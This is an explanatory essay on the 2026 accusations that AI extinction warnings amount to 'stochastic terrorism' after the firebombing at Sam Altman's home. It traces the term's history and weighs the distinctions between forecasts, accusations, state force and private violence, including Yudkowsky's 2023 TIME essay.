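# Stochastic terrorism accusations against AI doom rhetoric

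## The charge against AI warnings and the terms it uses

People use the term "stochastic terrorism" for mass communication that they say makes violence by individuals more likely, though no one can predict who will act or when. In 2026, people who warn that advanced artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity faced a version of this charge. On 10 April a man threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Two days later Sriram Krishnan, a technology investor who advises the White House on AI, wrote that "the doomers" should look hard at what they had "helped incite", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). PauseAI, a campaign group whose public chat server the suspect had used, condemned the attack. In its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence*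 (2026), the group also accused a handful of commentators of seizing on the attack to make the whole AI safety movement look extremist.

The accused man, Daniel Moreno-Gama, pleaded not guilty in May to attempted murder and attempted arson (AP, 2026). Prosecutors' claims about his motives are allegations. People were already arguing before a trial about who else should be held responsible for the attack.

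### The parties

Critics use "doomer" for people who think AI threatens human existence, a label that covers a wide range of people. Even Dossier, an outlet hostile to the movement, recounts that hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a 2023 statement comparing the risk from AI to that of nuclear weapons. Altman himself has spoken of disastrous outcomes. When he asked the public to calm the debate after the attack, Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* asked who had inflamed it.

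The warnings at the centre of the dispute come from a smaller group. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose best-known members hold that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human, and aligning it means giving it goals that humans could live with. Without that knowledge, they think, whoever builds one will probably kill everyone. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares made this case to the general public in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI's tone was already bleak before the book. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls a post from 1 April 2022, ostensibly a joke, that announced the institute's new strategy as "death with dignity".

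MIRI's researchers ask for a treaty. Scher (2025) presented a draft of the idea, based on work with colleagues at the institute, in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* Scher argued that the treaty has to be global because a superintelligence built anywhere would endanger people everywhere. Scher also wanted more time to solve all the safety problems, since a plan in which American companies race ahead of China might leave only a couple of months.

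PauseAI wants much the same thing and campaigns through protests, petitions and lobbying. Joep Meindertsma founded the group in Utrecht in May 2023. PauseAI (2024) calls on governments to halt the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, until developers can build them safely and under democratic control. The leading companies built such systems long ago, so the demand now amounts to stopping all frontier development. PauseAI US, led by Holly Elmore, is a separate organisation. Stop AI is also separate. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter launched it in 2024 after a falling-out over tactics, because they wanted to use illegal civil disobedience, which PauseAI rejects. Elmore told Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, "I kicked them out." Stop AI says that it has always been nonviolent and that it removed both founders in 2025.

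Accelerationists oppose all of these groups. They want companies to develop AI as fast as possible and think that slowing it does harm, for instance by delaying cures for disease. Not everyone who makes the charge is an accelerationist. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, said after the attack that putting dark ideas about AI into the world has "consequences". Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher with a newsletter called AI Panic, has made the charge in the most detail. San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, asked the nation to reflect on "incendiary rhetoric" about AI without naming a side.

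Some of the accusers have money at stake. Wright (2026) points out in *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $50 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that fights AI regulation and the candidates who support it. A charge that discredits the loudest advocates of regulation benefits the industry. That is a reason to check the charge carefully, but it doesn't show that the charge is false.

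### A working definition

"Stochastic" means random in the statistician's sense. An insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down this year but not which ones. People who apply the word to speech reason similarly. A speaker tells a large audience that some person or group is a menace, other people repeat the message, and nearly everyone who hears it does nothing. But suppose that in an audience of 20 million, one person a year would have attacked the target anyway, and the message doubles the rate to two attacks a year. The speaker gave no order and never met either attacker, and nobody can tell which of the two attacks the message caused.

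The numbers are invented, and it would take evidence to show whether anything like them holds for AI warnings. Krishnan and Lehane had the same mechanism in mind, though the words they used, "incite" and "consequences", are not the technical phrase "stochastic terrorism". Weiss-Blatt described the mechanism almost exactly when she told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise young, anxious followers "even without explicit calls for violence".

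Some people reserve the term "stochastic terrorism" for speakers who intend to stir up attacks while avoiding blame, while others apply it to any rhetoric that raises the risk of attacks. The definition here leaves out intent because the accusers of AI warnings mostly do too. Weiss-Blatt, for example, said of Elmore that "she's never advocating violence". This concedes a lot, since in ordinary English a terrorist wants people hurt or frightened for a political end. Without that intent, the accusation is only a claim about risk, though the word "terrorism" still suggests a motive.

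### Causal, moral and legal claims

Krishnan's phrase "helped incite" can mean that the warnings made the attack more likely, that the people who gave them are to blame, or that those people did something the law may punish. These claims need different evidence, but people easily confuse them, partly because "incite" is both an everyday verb and a legal term.

The causal claim is about probabilities, and its modest form is hard to dispute. Tech Policy Press published the argument that fear of the end times can lead people to do things they otherwise would not. Agustín Covarrubias, who co-directs Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, accepted roughly this modest form. He told reporters that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as a justification for extreme action, but he declined to blame the AI safety community.

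It is much harder to show that particular warnings caused a particular attack. A man who posts on PauseAI's server may have absorbed his fears there, or he may have gone there because he already had them. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), a writer who shares the worry about extinction, says in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that nobody knows which it was. There are other possible causes as well. Wright sees no reason to give Yudkowsky's arguments more weight than the perception that rich men were denying those arguments a fair political hearing. *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) reports a related view, that talk of AI as inevitable and disruptive can breed desperation. If raising the risk of violence is enough for guilt, the industry may be guilty too because of its own marketing.

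Even if a piece of writing did push the attacker to act, the writer is to blame only if something more was involved, such as falsehood, malice, or carelessness about an obvious danger. Days before the attack, the New Yorker published a long article about Altman's alleged deceptions. In his response, Altman called it "incendiary" and wondered aloud about the power of words and narratives. If he was right about its effect, the reporters would still have done nothing wrong by publishing accurate information about a powerful man.

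The hard cases involve carelessness. Wright holds that speakers are not morally responsible for what others do when "inspired or provoked" toward acts the speakers neither espoused nor meant to encourage. That seems too generous. After a report of a second incident at Altman's home, the San Francisco Standard ran a story that included his address and a photograph of the exterior, according to a post quoted by thezvi. Presumably no one at the paper wanted him hurt, but printing these details was still reckless. Wright's view partly accommodates this, since he accepts that lawful speech can deserve moral condemnation. The condemnation is then for the speech and its foreseeable risks, while responsibility for the crime remains with the person who committed it.

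People can also deserve blame for speech that causes no violence. thezvi describes members of the public cheering the firebombing in a comment section on Instagram, not on an AI safety forum. Those commenters would have behaved just as badly if no potential attacker had ever read their comments.

Legal liability is distinct from both. In US law, incitement is speech that the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and that is likely to produce it. A true threat conveys a serious intention to commit unlawful violence against someone. Neither offence requires an attack to take place, so a person can go to prison for a death threat that led to no violence. Much blameworthy speech is lawful, as is much speech that raises risks. Speech can also be illegal without being morally wrong, as it would be if a government with few protections for speech jailed a scientist for an honest warning.

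So proving the causal claim does not show that anyone deserves blame, let alone punishment. Defenders also cannot show that the warnings are harmless by pointing out that the Constitution protects them.

### Forecast, blame, demand for state force, call for private violence

The statements that draw these accusations vary at least as much as the accusations do. Sorting the statements into four kinds lets readers judge each speaker by what that speaker said.

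A forecast describes what will happen, usually under some condition, as in the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That forecast may be wrong, and many AI researchers think it is, but it contains no accusation of a crime and no call to action. Krishnan slightly misquoted it when he called the attack its "logical outcome". thezvi defends such statements as claims about cause and effect when the speaker believes them, and contrasts them with calling anyone who tries to build superintelligence a mass murderer.

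Some AI warnings assign guilt to identifiable people. Stop AI described its protests as an effort to delay OpenAI's "attempted murder of everyone" and of all other life on the planet, according to Garry's List, a site hostile to the movement. The site also asserts that Moreno-Gama read this language and concluded that killing Altman was self-defence for the human race, but this account of his reasoning is the site's inference. The underlying worry is still reasonable. Most people believe that one may use force to stop a murder in progress, so calling a company's work attempted murder supplies a premise that a forecast alone does not contain. thezvi urges people who share his fears to stop using "murderer" and "evil" even where they consider the words accurate.

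A demand for state force is a call for a government to make a rule and enforce it. Scher's proposed treaty and PauseAI's proposed halt on training are both such demands. To be effective, both would need inspectors, penalties and, in the end, police. Enforcement between states could extend to military force, which is why Yudkowsky's 2023 essay in TIME magazine caused such an uproar. Critics have often treated these demands as threats of violence. By that standard, everyone who supports a tax or a speed limit is threatening violence. One can object to a proposed law as tyrannical or dangerous, and a treaty that risked war would deserve that scrutiny. But the person who proposes it is addressing legislators and voters, who can refuse.

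A call for private violence asks individuals to attack. The clearest example in the AI dispute comes from the accused attacker, Moreno-Gama. *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026) describes a document entitled "Your Last Warning", which officers allegedly found on him. According to prosecutors, it advocated killing the chief executives of AI companies and their investors, gave names and purported addresses, and asked others to join. Its author seems to have known that he was calling for violence. Fortune (2026) quotes him as writing that if he was going to "advocate for others to kill and commit crimes", he had to lead by example.

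Some real statements are hard to classify. In December 2025 Moreno-Gama posted on PauseAI's server that "we are close to midnight, it's time to actually act", according to Goldman. The first half is a forecast, but the second could mean joining a march or setting a fire, and a moderator reading it that winter had no sure way to tell which. Taunts can be hard to classify too. One opponent asked Elmore why, if stopping AI mattered so much, she did not "go bomb a data center". He was presumably calling her a hypocrite, but his question has the form of a call for private violence, which his side accuses hers of inciting.

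Labels such as "doomer rhetoric" or "stochastic terrorism" hide these differences, and people on both sides can exploit that. An accuser can point to a document that lists targets and then demand silence from people who published a forecast. Shoshana Weissmann, in a post that thezvi reproduces, said that those "promoting the idea of AI ending humanity" were contributing to the violence and that it had to stop. She did not ask whether the idea was true, and under that rule nobody could report a lethal danger in a new technology, however good the evidence. A defender can answer a complaint about the word "murderer" by insisting on the right to warn about extinction, which the complaint did not dispute.

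A serious objection to these distinctions is that the forecast alone may lead to violence. Someone who believes that a few named executives are about to kill everyone on earth may conclude that violence is justified without hearing the word "murderer" or any instruction. Several of the posters whom thezvi collects go further and say that this is the only coherent conclusion. Soares answered that high stakes "don't transform bad strategies into good ones", and that a person can believe in the danger while seeing that an attack on an executive is wrong and would not stop the technology. That argument is logically right, but it doesn't establish how many frightened listeners reason as Soares does.

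## The 2011 Tucson shooting and the origin of the term

Before anyone used the word "stochastic" about political speech, insurers had to estimate how many terrorist attacks to expect without knowing who would commit them. They needed to price terrorism cover after al-Qaeda's attacks of 11 September 2001. In *Quantitative Terrorism Risk Assessment* (2002), Gordon Woo, the chief architect of a terrorism model at Risk Management Solutions, compared the job to insuring Californian buildings against earthquakes. No seismologist can say when and where the next big earthquake will strike, but an analyst can still estimate the chance that earthquakes will cost an insurer more than a certain sum this year. Woo thought analysts could do the same for bombs and hijackings.

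In a section of the paper headed "A stochastic terrorism model", Woo models security as either relaxed or strict. While it is relaxed, very large attacks succeed at a rate of U per year, and each success makes governments tighten security. While it is strict, no such attack succeeds, and security relaxes again at a rate of V per year. In the long run, security is relaxed for a fraction V/(U + V) of the time, so successful attacks happen at a rate of UV/(U + V). If U is 1 and V is 0.5, a relaxed period lasts a year on average, a strict one lasts two, and an insurer should expect one very large attack every three years. If governments kept security strict for four years on average instead of two, it would be one every five years.

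In Woo's model, the random element is the timing of attacks by an organisation that fully intends to commit them. Publicity matters mainly after an attack, because a group whose message is still fresh in the public's mind has less need to strike again. Woo also mentions scattered sympathisers, with no long record of radical links, who might act in response to calls to jihad on radio, television or the internet. But he doesn't include them in the formula, and he doesn't call the preachers who make these calls stochastic terrorists.

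### Palin's map

On 8 January 2011, Jared Lee Loughner shot Gabrielle Giffords, a Democratic member of Congress, in the head while she was meeting constituents outside a supermarket near Tucson, Arizona. She survived, but he killed six people, including a nine-year-old girl, and wounded a dozen others.

People began to blame Sarah Palin, the Republican candidate for vice-president in 2008, almost at once. In 2010 her political action committee had published a map with crosshairs over 20 Democratic districts that it hoped to win, including Giffords's. Giffords had objected at the time that people who do such things have to realise "there are consequences to that action", according to a press report that a reader quoted on Astral Codex Ten, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander. After the shooting the comedian Frank Conniff taunted Palin about the crosshairs, and Randi Zuckerberg, a Facebook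 executive, said that many users were asking whether Palin was to blame. Palin denied that the symbols were meant as gun sights.

Some commentators urged caution. The journalist James Fallows, quoted in *James Fallows on Political Shootings* (Schneier, 2011), observed that the politics behind an assassination is often obscure, personal or a product of mental disorder, although he thought the tone of an era could have some bearing on violence. *The Other Hands on the Barrel* (Sussman, 2011) called such caution "rubbish", arguing that even deranged people take their vocabulary and preoccupations from the culture around them. That may well be true, but a culture can shape the form of a man's delusions without making him more likely to shoot someone. Sussman's point also gives no reason to single out one map from everything else Loughner might have seen.

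Investigators found no sign that Loughner had seen the map. His grudge against Giffords began more than two years before it appeared. At one of her public events in 2007, he asked her a question about government and the meaning of words, and he resented her answer. In his safe, investigators found a letter thanking him for coming and an envelope on which he had written "My assassination" and "Giffords". Doctors diagnosed schizophrenia, and in 2012, after treatment, he pleaded guilty and received several life sentences.

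The New York Times nevertheless revived the link in June 2017, after a gunman opened fire on Republican congressmen at baseball practice in Virginia. That evening the paper published an editorial, "America's Lethal Politics", which said of Loughner's attack in Tucson that "the link to political incitement was clear". James Bennet, who ran the editorial page, had added the claim to a colleague's draft. The paper corrected it the next day, and Palin sued for defamation. Bennet testified that he had not meant to say the map caused the Tucson shooting, which is hard to reconcile with the sentence he published.

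Because Palin is a public figure, she had to prove that the Times knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The case went to trial in February 2022. While the jurors were still deliberating, Judge Jed Rakoff announced that he would dismiss the suit whatever they decided, and they then found for the Times. An appeals court ordered a second trial, partly because some jurors had learned of the judge's ruling from phone alerts. In April 2025 a new jury also found the Times not liable. Neither verdict meant that the editorial's claim about the map was true, and the paper had long since withdrawn it. The verdicts show how hard it is for a well-known speaker to win damages for a false accusation of this kind. Yudkowsky or Altman would have to meet the same standard of proof.

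### How a blogger turned the term on speakers

The new meaning of "stochastic terrorism" dates from the days after the shooting, when few people knew Loughner's motive. G2geek, a blogger on the left-wing site Daily Kos, defined it as the use of mass communications to stir up "random lone wolves" to commit acts that are "statistically predictable but individually unpredictable". In this usage, the speaker is the stochastic terrorist. G2geek had in mind the Fox News hosts Glenn Beck, Bill O'Reilly and Sean Hannity. Angove (2024), in *Stochastic terrorism*, notes that the post compared their methods to Osama bin Laden's.

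The phrase caught on quickly among like-minded bloggers. By 13 January, Eville Times' *Stochastic Terrorism* (2011) had applied it to Tucson, conceding that there was no direct cause and effect, "but that's pretty much exactly what Plausible Deniability is all about". If the lack of a causal link is treated as evidence of the speaker's cunning, no investigation could clear anyone.

G2Geek (2014) later explained the idea with an invented case in *Stochastic Terrorism G2Geek replies*. An al-Qaeda spokesman emails 1,000 people a link to a video that tells each of them to kill one person. Of the 300 who watch it, 30 commit murders within a month, though none of them know each other. G2Geek then changes the story in stages, first having the spokesman put the video on YouTube, where 300,000 people watch it. Next, on legal advice, the spokesman replaces the instruction to kill with talk of a duty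 to "destroy the infidels". In the last version, he is an American demagogue with a show on a major network.

The evidence that the speech caused the violence becomes much weaker as the audience grows, though G2Geek thinks that nothing substantial changes apart from the extra work for detectives. If 30 murderers all came from a group of 300 people who had watched the same video, nobody would put it down to coincidence. But if one American in a hundred watches a popular television programme, about one murderer in a hundred will watch it too, even if the programme has no effect on anyone. The speech in G2Geek's story also changes, from a call for private violence to a broadcast that may do no more than denounce people.

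In 2014, G2Geek tightened the definition to cover only "deliberate or reckless" use of mass communications, and wished that the law would adopt it. But Popula's *four notes on stochastic terrorism* (2019) describes how the meaning drifted from mass media towards the "public demonization of a person or group" in general. By then the term had spread well beyond blogs. Dictionary.com published a special feature on it after searches for the term rose by more than 63,000 per cent following a mass shooting in Texas in 2019.

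### Byron Williams and Floyd Corkins

G2Geek had a much better example than Tucson, from six months earlier. In July 2010 Byron Williams set out for San Francisco to kill people at the Tides Foundation, a progressive grant-making charity, and at the American Civil Liberties Union. Highway patrol officers stopped him for driving erratically, and he fought a gun battle with them. Angove summarises the evidence from a book on lone-wolf terrorism by the criminologists Mark Hamm and Ramón Spaaij. Beck had attacked Tides on air 29 times in the 18 months before. People close to Williams said that he watched Beck's show avidly, and Williams named Beck as his "primary source" for some of his beliefs about the two organisations. G2Geek adds that Williams called Beck his "schoolteacher" and that two of the broadcasts about Tides came in the week before the attempt. An Alameda County jury convicted Williams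 in 2014, and he received a 401-year sentence.

In the other well-documented case, the politics were reversed. In August 2012 Floyd Corkins, a gay-rights activist, walked into the Washington office of the Family Research Council, a conservative Christian lobby group. He carried a gun and fifteen sandwiches from Chick-fil-A, a restaurant chain whose chief executive opposed same-sex marriage. He meant to kill the staff and smear the sandwiches on them. He wounded the building's manager, who overpowered him. Corkins told the FBI that he had found the group through the Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC), a civil-rights organisation that tracks extremists. The SPLC had put the council on its "Hate Map", and the council called the SPLC reckless.

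In both cases the evidence came from the attackers rather than from commentators. Each man named his source and went after a target that the source had singled out. The choice of target is stronger evidence in Williams's case, because Tides was an obscure foundation that few people outside Beck's audience had much reason to hate, whereas Loughner shot his own district's representative, whom he had met. Williams watched the broadcasts before he set out, and Corkins consulted the map before he attacked, but Loughner had fixed on Giffords before Palin's committee drew its map.

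Even so, a documented link can mean different things. Beck seems to have given Williams his reasons for wanting to attack Tides. Corkins already had a grievance against opponents of gay rights and used the SPLC's map to find some of them. Without the map he might easily have picked another group, and he had already chosen Chick-fil-A as a further target. If so, the SPLC affected who was attacked but not how many attacks there were. The Williams case is therefore better evidence that a speaker can raise the risk of violence, but it isn't proof. Williams was angry and armed, and he might have taken up any enemy his favourite programme offered. Facing prison, he also had an obvious interest in saying that someone else gave him the idea.

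### Originator, amplifier and receiver

*Stochastic Terrorism and the Authoritarian Mindset* (2025), by Molly Amman, a lawyer and retired FBI profiler, and J. Reid Meloy, a forensic psychologist, develops the idea into a fuller model with three kinds of participant. The originator is a charismatic public figure, or an organisation with a large reach, who attacks a person or group in pursuit of a political goal, typically without saying anything specific about violence. Amplifiers, such as news outlets and social media users, repeat the message until the audience comes to see the target as less than human. The receiver is a stranger to the originator. At a moment nobody else can predict, he concludes that the target is about to do terrible, probably existential harm, and that violence is justified and necessary to prevent it.

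The last step, which Amman and Meloy call "last resort" thinking, is the most interesting for the dispute over AI. The receiver believes that any better options than violence are gone and that time is running out. He can then regard an attack as self-defence, which lets someone who thinks of himself as peaceful plan a killing without feeling that he has contradicted himself. Originators encourage this thinking when they present a threat as existential and urgent, and when they stress that it will harm the listener personally. However, Amman and Meloy give most weight to disgust. They argue that a person who is angry with an opponent wants him out of the way, while a person who has learned to see him as vermin or disease wants to exterminate him.

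Investigators can use the part of this model that concerns the receiver without deciding whether any broadcaster was at fault. Amman and Meloy cite research on warning signs in which three behaviours distinguished terrorist attackers from other people who worried the security services. The attackers had begun to research and prepare, had come to see themselves as soldiers for a cause, and showed last-resort thinking.

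The originator's role is much less clear. Amman and Meloy do not require intent, and allow for anything from naivety to a full hope that someone will be killed. They also say that politicians use the same rhetorical devices for harmless purposes all the time, so an observer can't identify an originator from the style of a speech. Their opening example doesn't clarify this much either. In 1170, after Henry II's outburst against Thomas Becket, the Archbishop of Canterbury, four knights rode to Canterbury and murdered him. Henry was speaking to men of his own household who, unlike a broadcaster's unknown viewer, depended on his favour and had every reason to treat his wishes as orders.

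A further difficulty is that Amman and Meloy consider the process complete only when violence has occurred, whereas Woo's insurers wanted a figure before an attack. If two broadcasters said the same words to equally large audiences, and a listener of only one committed an attack, only that broadcaster would have taken part in stochastic terrorism by Amman and Meloy's account. People therefore apply the label by starting from an attack and looking back for someone who had spoken harshly about the victim. If the victim is well known, they will nearly always find someone, as they found Palin.

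### Intent, falsehood and a missing threshold

James Angove, a researcher at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law, wants to keep the concept but thinks most versions of it are too broad. Hamm and Spaaij, for example, discuss the Corkins case as stochastic terrorism without asking whether the SPLC intended harm or had described the council accurately. Angove objects that, on that approach, anyone who correctly called a group hateful would risk becoming a terrorist if a stranger attacked it. The same would apply to whistle-blowers who expose war crimes and scientists who describe the danger from organisations that contribute to climate breakdown.

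Many writers try to solve this by requiring that the speaker "demonise" the target. Angove replies that people also use this word for fair criticism. Marine Le Pen's party in France, for example, called its rebranding "de-demonisation", though he considers the associations with Nazi sympathies that it wanted to shed entirely accurate. He therefore proposes that an attack should also count as stochastic terrorism only if its inspiration involved "false or misleading demonisation" of the target. If agitators truthfully tell workers that factory owners exploit them, Angove would not hold the agitators responsible for inflaming anyone. He would if they said that the owners had been beheading workers or were a different species. Dehumanising language, such as calling people vermin, always meets this condition because it is false.

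Angove asks who should decide what is true, and answers that he is offering a theory, not a rule for officials to apply. He adds that people can generally recognise deceitful rhetoric, much as they know when a salesman is cheating them. This works for claims about beheadings in factories, but it helps little with claims that experts dispute in good faith.

His condition also leaves out some speech that is both true and dangerous, such as a list of abortion providers' addresses that are all correct. One of Alexander's readers raised the Nuremberg Files, a website that published personal details of abortion providers, as a test for any rule about such speech.

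Angove also complains that the concept puts too much weight on individual speakers. The man who murdered ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo in 2022 cited no particular broadcaster. He believed a racist conspiracy theory that politicians and television hosts in several countries had been spreading for years. Commentators still called the attack stochastic terrorism. Angove thinks they were right to see a pattern, but that looking for one demagogue to blame can hide how ordinary the ideas had become.

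Alexander objects to the accusation itself in *Against "Stochastic Terrorism"*, a post on Astral Codex Ten that uses examples from both left and right. One reader who broadly agreed with the post argued that the accusation has expanded far beyond the cases that could justify it, and that people now use it to chill speech they don't like. A writer in UnHerd called the concept a "rhetorical hammer" for attacking opponents and justifying censorship. This Is Common Sense, an opinion site, defended the conservative broadcaster Matt Walsh, whose critics had applied the term to his campaign against medical treatment for transgender children. The site complained that a person could now earn the label merely by reporting something that is happening and judging it to be bad.

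Whatever one thinks of Walsh's reporting, this is a problem for any definition based only on whether speech made violence more likely. Suppose a newspaper accurately reports that a company has poisoned a river, and the story raises the chance that someone will attack the company's chief executive from one in a million to two in a million. Under such a definition, the story would count as stochastic terrorism even though the paper was doing its job, and so would almost all strong criticism of a named person. Jokes could count too. In Skepchick's *Is Libs of TikTok a Stochastic Terrorist?*, a blogger says she would not be to blame if one humourless fan acted on her joke about holding up a boss for Christmas bonuses. Most people would agree, presumably because the chance was so small and she had no reason to expect it. But none of the definitions above sets a level of risk below which a speaker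 is not to blame.

Defenders of the term have several replies. G2Geek agrees that it would be meaningless as a general insult, and claims to use "terrorism" strictly in the FBI's sense of criminal threats or acts of violence for ideological ends. This reply fails because, by that definition, the viewer who starts shooting is a terrorist but the broadcaster, who has neither threatened nor attacked anyone, is not. Amman and Meloy give a better answer. They say they are describing a process, not proposing an offence, and that the term has no meaning in law. They add that an originator would typically lack the guilty mind needed for a conviction. This defence is reasonable for a chapter written for specialists, but not for using the term on television.

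The strongest reply came from readers of Astral Codex Ten who accepted much of Alexander's criticism. One argued that the term describes something real even if it is misused, since some speakers clearly want to get people hurt but avoid saying so. Another suggested replacing the label with a moral duty to take particular care with the facts when accusing someone of something terrible enough to provoke violence. That duty would still allow well-founded warnings. It would also apply to anyone who says that a speaker has caused a shooting, and the Times's editorial on Palin would have violated it.

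### Extinction warnings under a broad and a narrow definition

If neither intent nor falsehood matters, extinction warnings easily qualify as stochastic terrorism once somebody commits an attack and cites them. In some ways they fit Amman and Meloy's description of dangerous rhetoric better than ordinary political speech does. The threat is literally existential, it includes the listener and everyone the listener loves, and the people who give the warnings usually say that there is little time left. But a bare forecast, unlike Stop AI's talk of "attempted murder", expresses no hostility towards anyone.

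The broad definition covers far too many people, including Altman and the hundreds of researchers and executives who signed the 2023 statement. It would also cover public health officials who warn of a deadly pandemic if a frightened listener attacked a laboratory. If a charge fits Altman about as well as it fits Yudkowsky, nobody can use it to decide which of them has spoken irresponsibly.

Under Angove's narrower definition, much depends on whether the warnings are true, which nobody can settle now. A sincere forecast that proves wrong is not a deception, but it could still be misleading if the speaker hid serious doubts or presented a rough guess as a certainty to frighten people. G2Geek's revised definition focuses on the speaker's state of mind. Someone who believes the forecast and doesn't want violence is not deliberately stirring it up, so the argument would be about recklessness,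 which depends on what the speaker could foresee and what they did about it.

Accusations of murder come closer than forecasts to meeting both of these narrower definitions. Calling someone a murderer normally implies that they intend to kill. Most executives who build AI presumably expect to survive it, so the accusation may well be false even if the forecast of extinction is correct. A speaker who repeats it to a frightened audience should not be surprised if someone takes it literally. An accuser would still need evidence like that linking Williams to Beck to blame the speaker for a particular attack.

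## Yudkowsky's 2023 TIME essay and the use of state force

People were accusing Yudkowsky of calling for violence three years before the attack on Altman's home, citing an essay that TIME published on 29 March 2023. An open letter had just called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for far too little. He believed that learning to make a superhuman AI safe could easily take 30 years.

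Yudkowsky proposed an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, the computations that produce new AI models, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. Governments would shut down the biggest clusters of GPUs, the chips that do this work, and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power anyone could use for training, and lower the cap as training methods became more efficient.

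The uproar was over how Yudkowsky proposed to treat countries outside the agreement. If one of them started building a GPU cluster, he wrote, the others should fear a war less than a breach of the ban and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wrote that nuclear-armed allies should make it known that they would "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent large training runs. He was calling for a drastic use of state force. A reporter raised the essay at a White House press briefing.

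### The accusation

Mike Solana, who runs the technology newsletter Pirate Wires, replied in April 2023 with *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)*. He wrote that Yudkowsky had moved the debate "in the direction of violence", and that the only violence in the scenario that wasn't speculative was the violence Yudkowsky had just suggested. He compared people who fear AI with opponents of abortion. He said he had never believed that people who called abortion murder meant it, except for those who planted pipe bombs at clinics. Likewise, he didn't expect Yudkowsky, who mostly went on podcasts, to arm himself against the engineers down the road. But he worried that some unstable person would, and wrote, "You're going to get someone killed."

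Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected mainly to the risk of war. It argued that if China bombed a data centre in San Antonio, or the United States bombed one in China, the two countries would be at war, and a full nuclear exchange could kill billions. The headline is blunt but defensible, since Yudkowsky did rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a nuclear exchange. But the article wrongly reported that he wanted governments to threaten nuclear strikes on countries that continued AI research.

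In June the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen extended the charge to a whole camp, writing in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that the "true believers in killer AI" held a position so extreme that it was "already calling for physical violence". He compared them to Californian cults, including the Manson Family. Alan Jacobs, who published an annotated copy of the essay, objected that Yudkowsky was about as extreme as critics of AI get, and that Andreessen was treating him as typical. The people who signed the open letter, for instance, had asked for a six-month pause.

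### Force under law

Yudkowsky answered on Twitter the day after the essay appeared. He agreed that his proposal rested on force, because every law does. People who defy the law go to jail, he argued, and if they try to escape, someone may shoot them. He said an effective treaty may mean sanctions that starve families, or a war. He had mentioned the airstrike because he thought that anyone who asks for a law should be honest about the harm that enforcing it can cause, a principle he took from George Orwell and the novelist Robert Heinlein.

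But Yudkowsky insisted that lawful force differs from unlawful force, and that "violence" in ordinary speech usually means the unlawful kind. His example was a city councillor who enforces rules against new housing. He thinks such rules are wrong and admits that force backs them, but he argued that someone who shot the councillor and then protested that the councillor had been violent would be misusing the word. He didn't claim that legality makes force right, and he allowed that one could make a case for John Brown, who took up arms against American slavery.

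A day later, Yudkowsky explained that he had meant allies should be ready to destroy a dangerous data centre with conventional weapons, even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation. He still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He said he had spelled out the threat because countries blunder into wars when they don't know what will make others fight. He conceded that most treaties bind only their signatories and that attacking a non-signatory would be "extraordinary". He cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor, as a precedent.

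The nuclear idea his critics raised had some basis in Yudkowsky's own remarks. Speaking off the cuff before he wrote the essay, he had imagined a treaty under which the United States and China would both use nuclear weapons. When a reader reminded him of this in 2026, he said he had forgotten the remark, and he retracted it and apologised.

He also complains that opponents attribute the phrase "bombing datacenters" to him. He never used it, but an airstrike is a bombing, so the paraphrase is fair but incomplete. It omits that an alliance of states would do the bombing, after a country had defied the ban and ignored warnings.

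### "Only Law Can Prevent Extinction"

After the firebombing of Altman's home, Yudkowsky explained the distinction between state force and other violence at length in a post called *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He first argues that state force is tolerable because people can foresee and avoid it. In a country that works well, violence comes from a few sources, such as the national government and the city, and almost anyone can learn their rules. People can pay their taxes "and then not get shot". He grants that the rules may be unjust and that a bullet does the same harm whoever fires it, but people can still plan their lives around the rules. Most of them, he says, feel less threatened by someone who calls for a law than by someone who calls for violence in the streets.

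He then asks who should regulate a dangerous product. If it endangers only customers who know the risk, he would by default leave the decision to them and the company. Cigarette smoke harms bystanders, so cities or countries can try different rules and people can decide where to live. A superintelligence could kill people on the other side of the planet, so he concludes, as Scher did, that a ban has to work everywhere. A single exception, even for Iceland, would defeat it. Under the treaty that MIRI has drafted, governments would collect the specialised chips in a limited number of data centres and allow their use only under international supervision.

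Yudkowsky then argues that private violence cannot stop AI development. If Demis Hassabis tried to shut down Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory he runs, Google would replace him. If a government ruined one AI company, others would buy the chips it no longer could. If the researcher about to make the next discovery died, somebody else would make a different one a few months later. Blocking one coal-fired power station keeps some carbon dioxide out of the air, but in his view stopping 5 per cent of AI research would save nobody and only delay everyone's death slightly. He thinks desperation changes none of this, just as a father's certainty that his child has terminal cancer would not make killing puppies a cure.

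Yudkowsky also argues that violence damages the cause, because movements that resort to it lose the sympathy of the public and politicians. Some accelerationists have taunted people who fear extinction for not turning violent. He takes this as a sign that the accelerationists expect to gain from an attack, since they would be unlikely to encourage violence if they thought it could stop AI.

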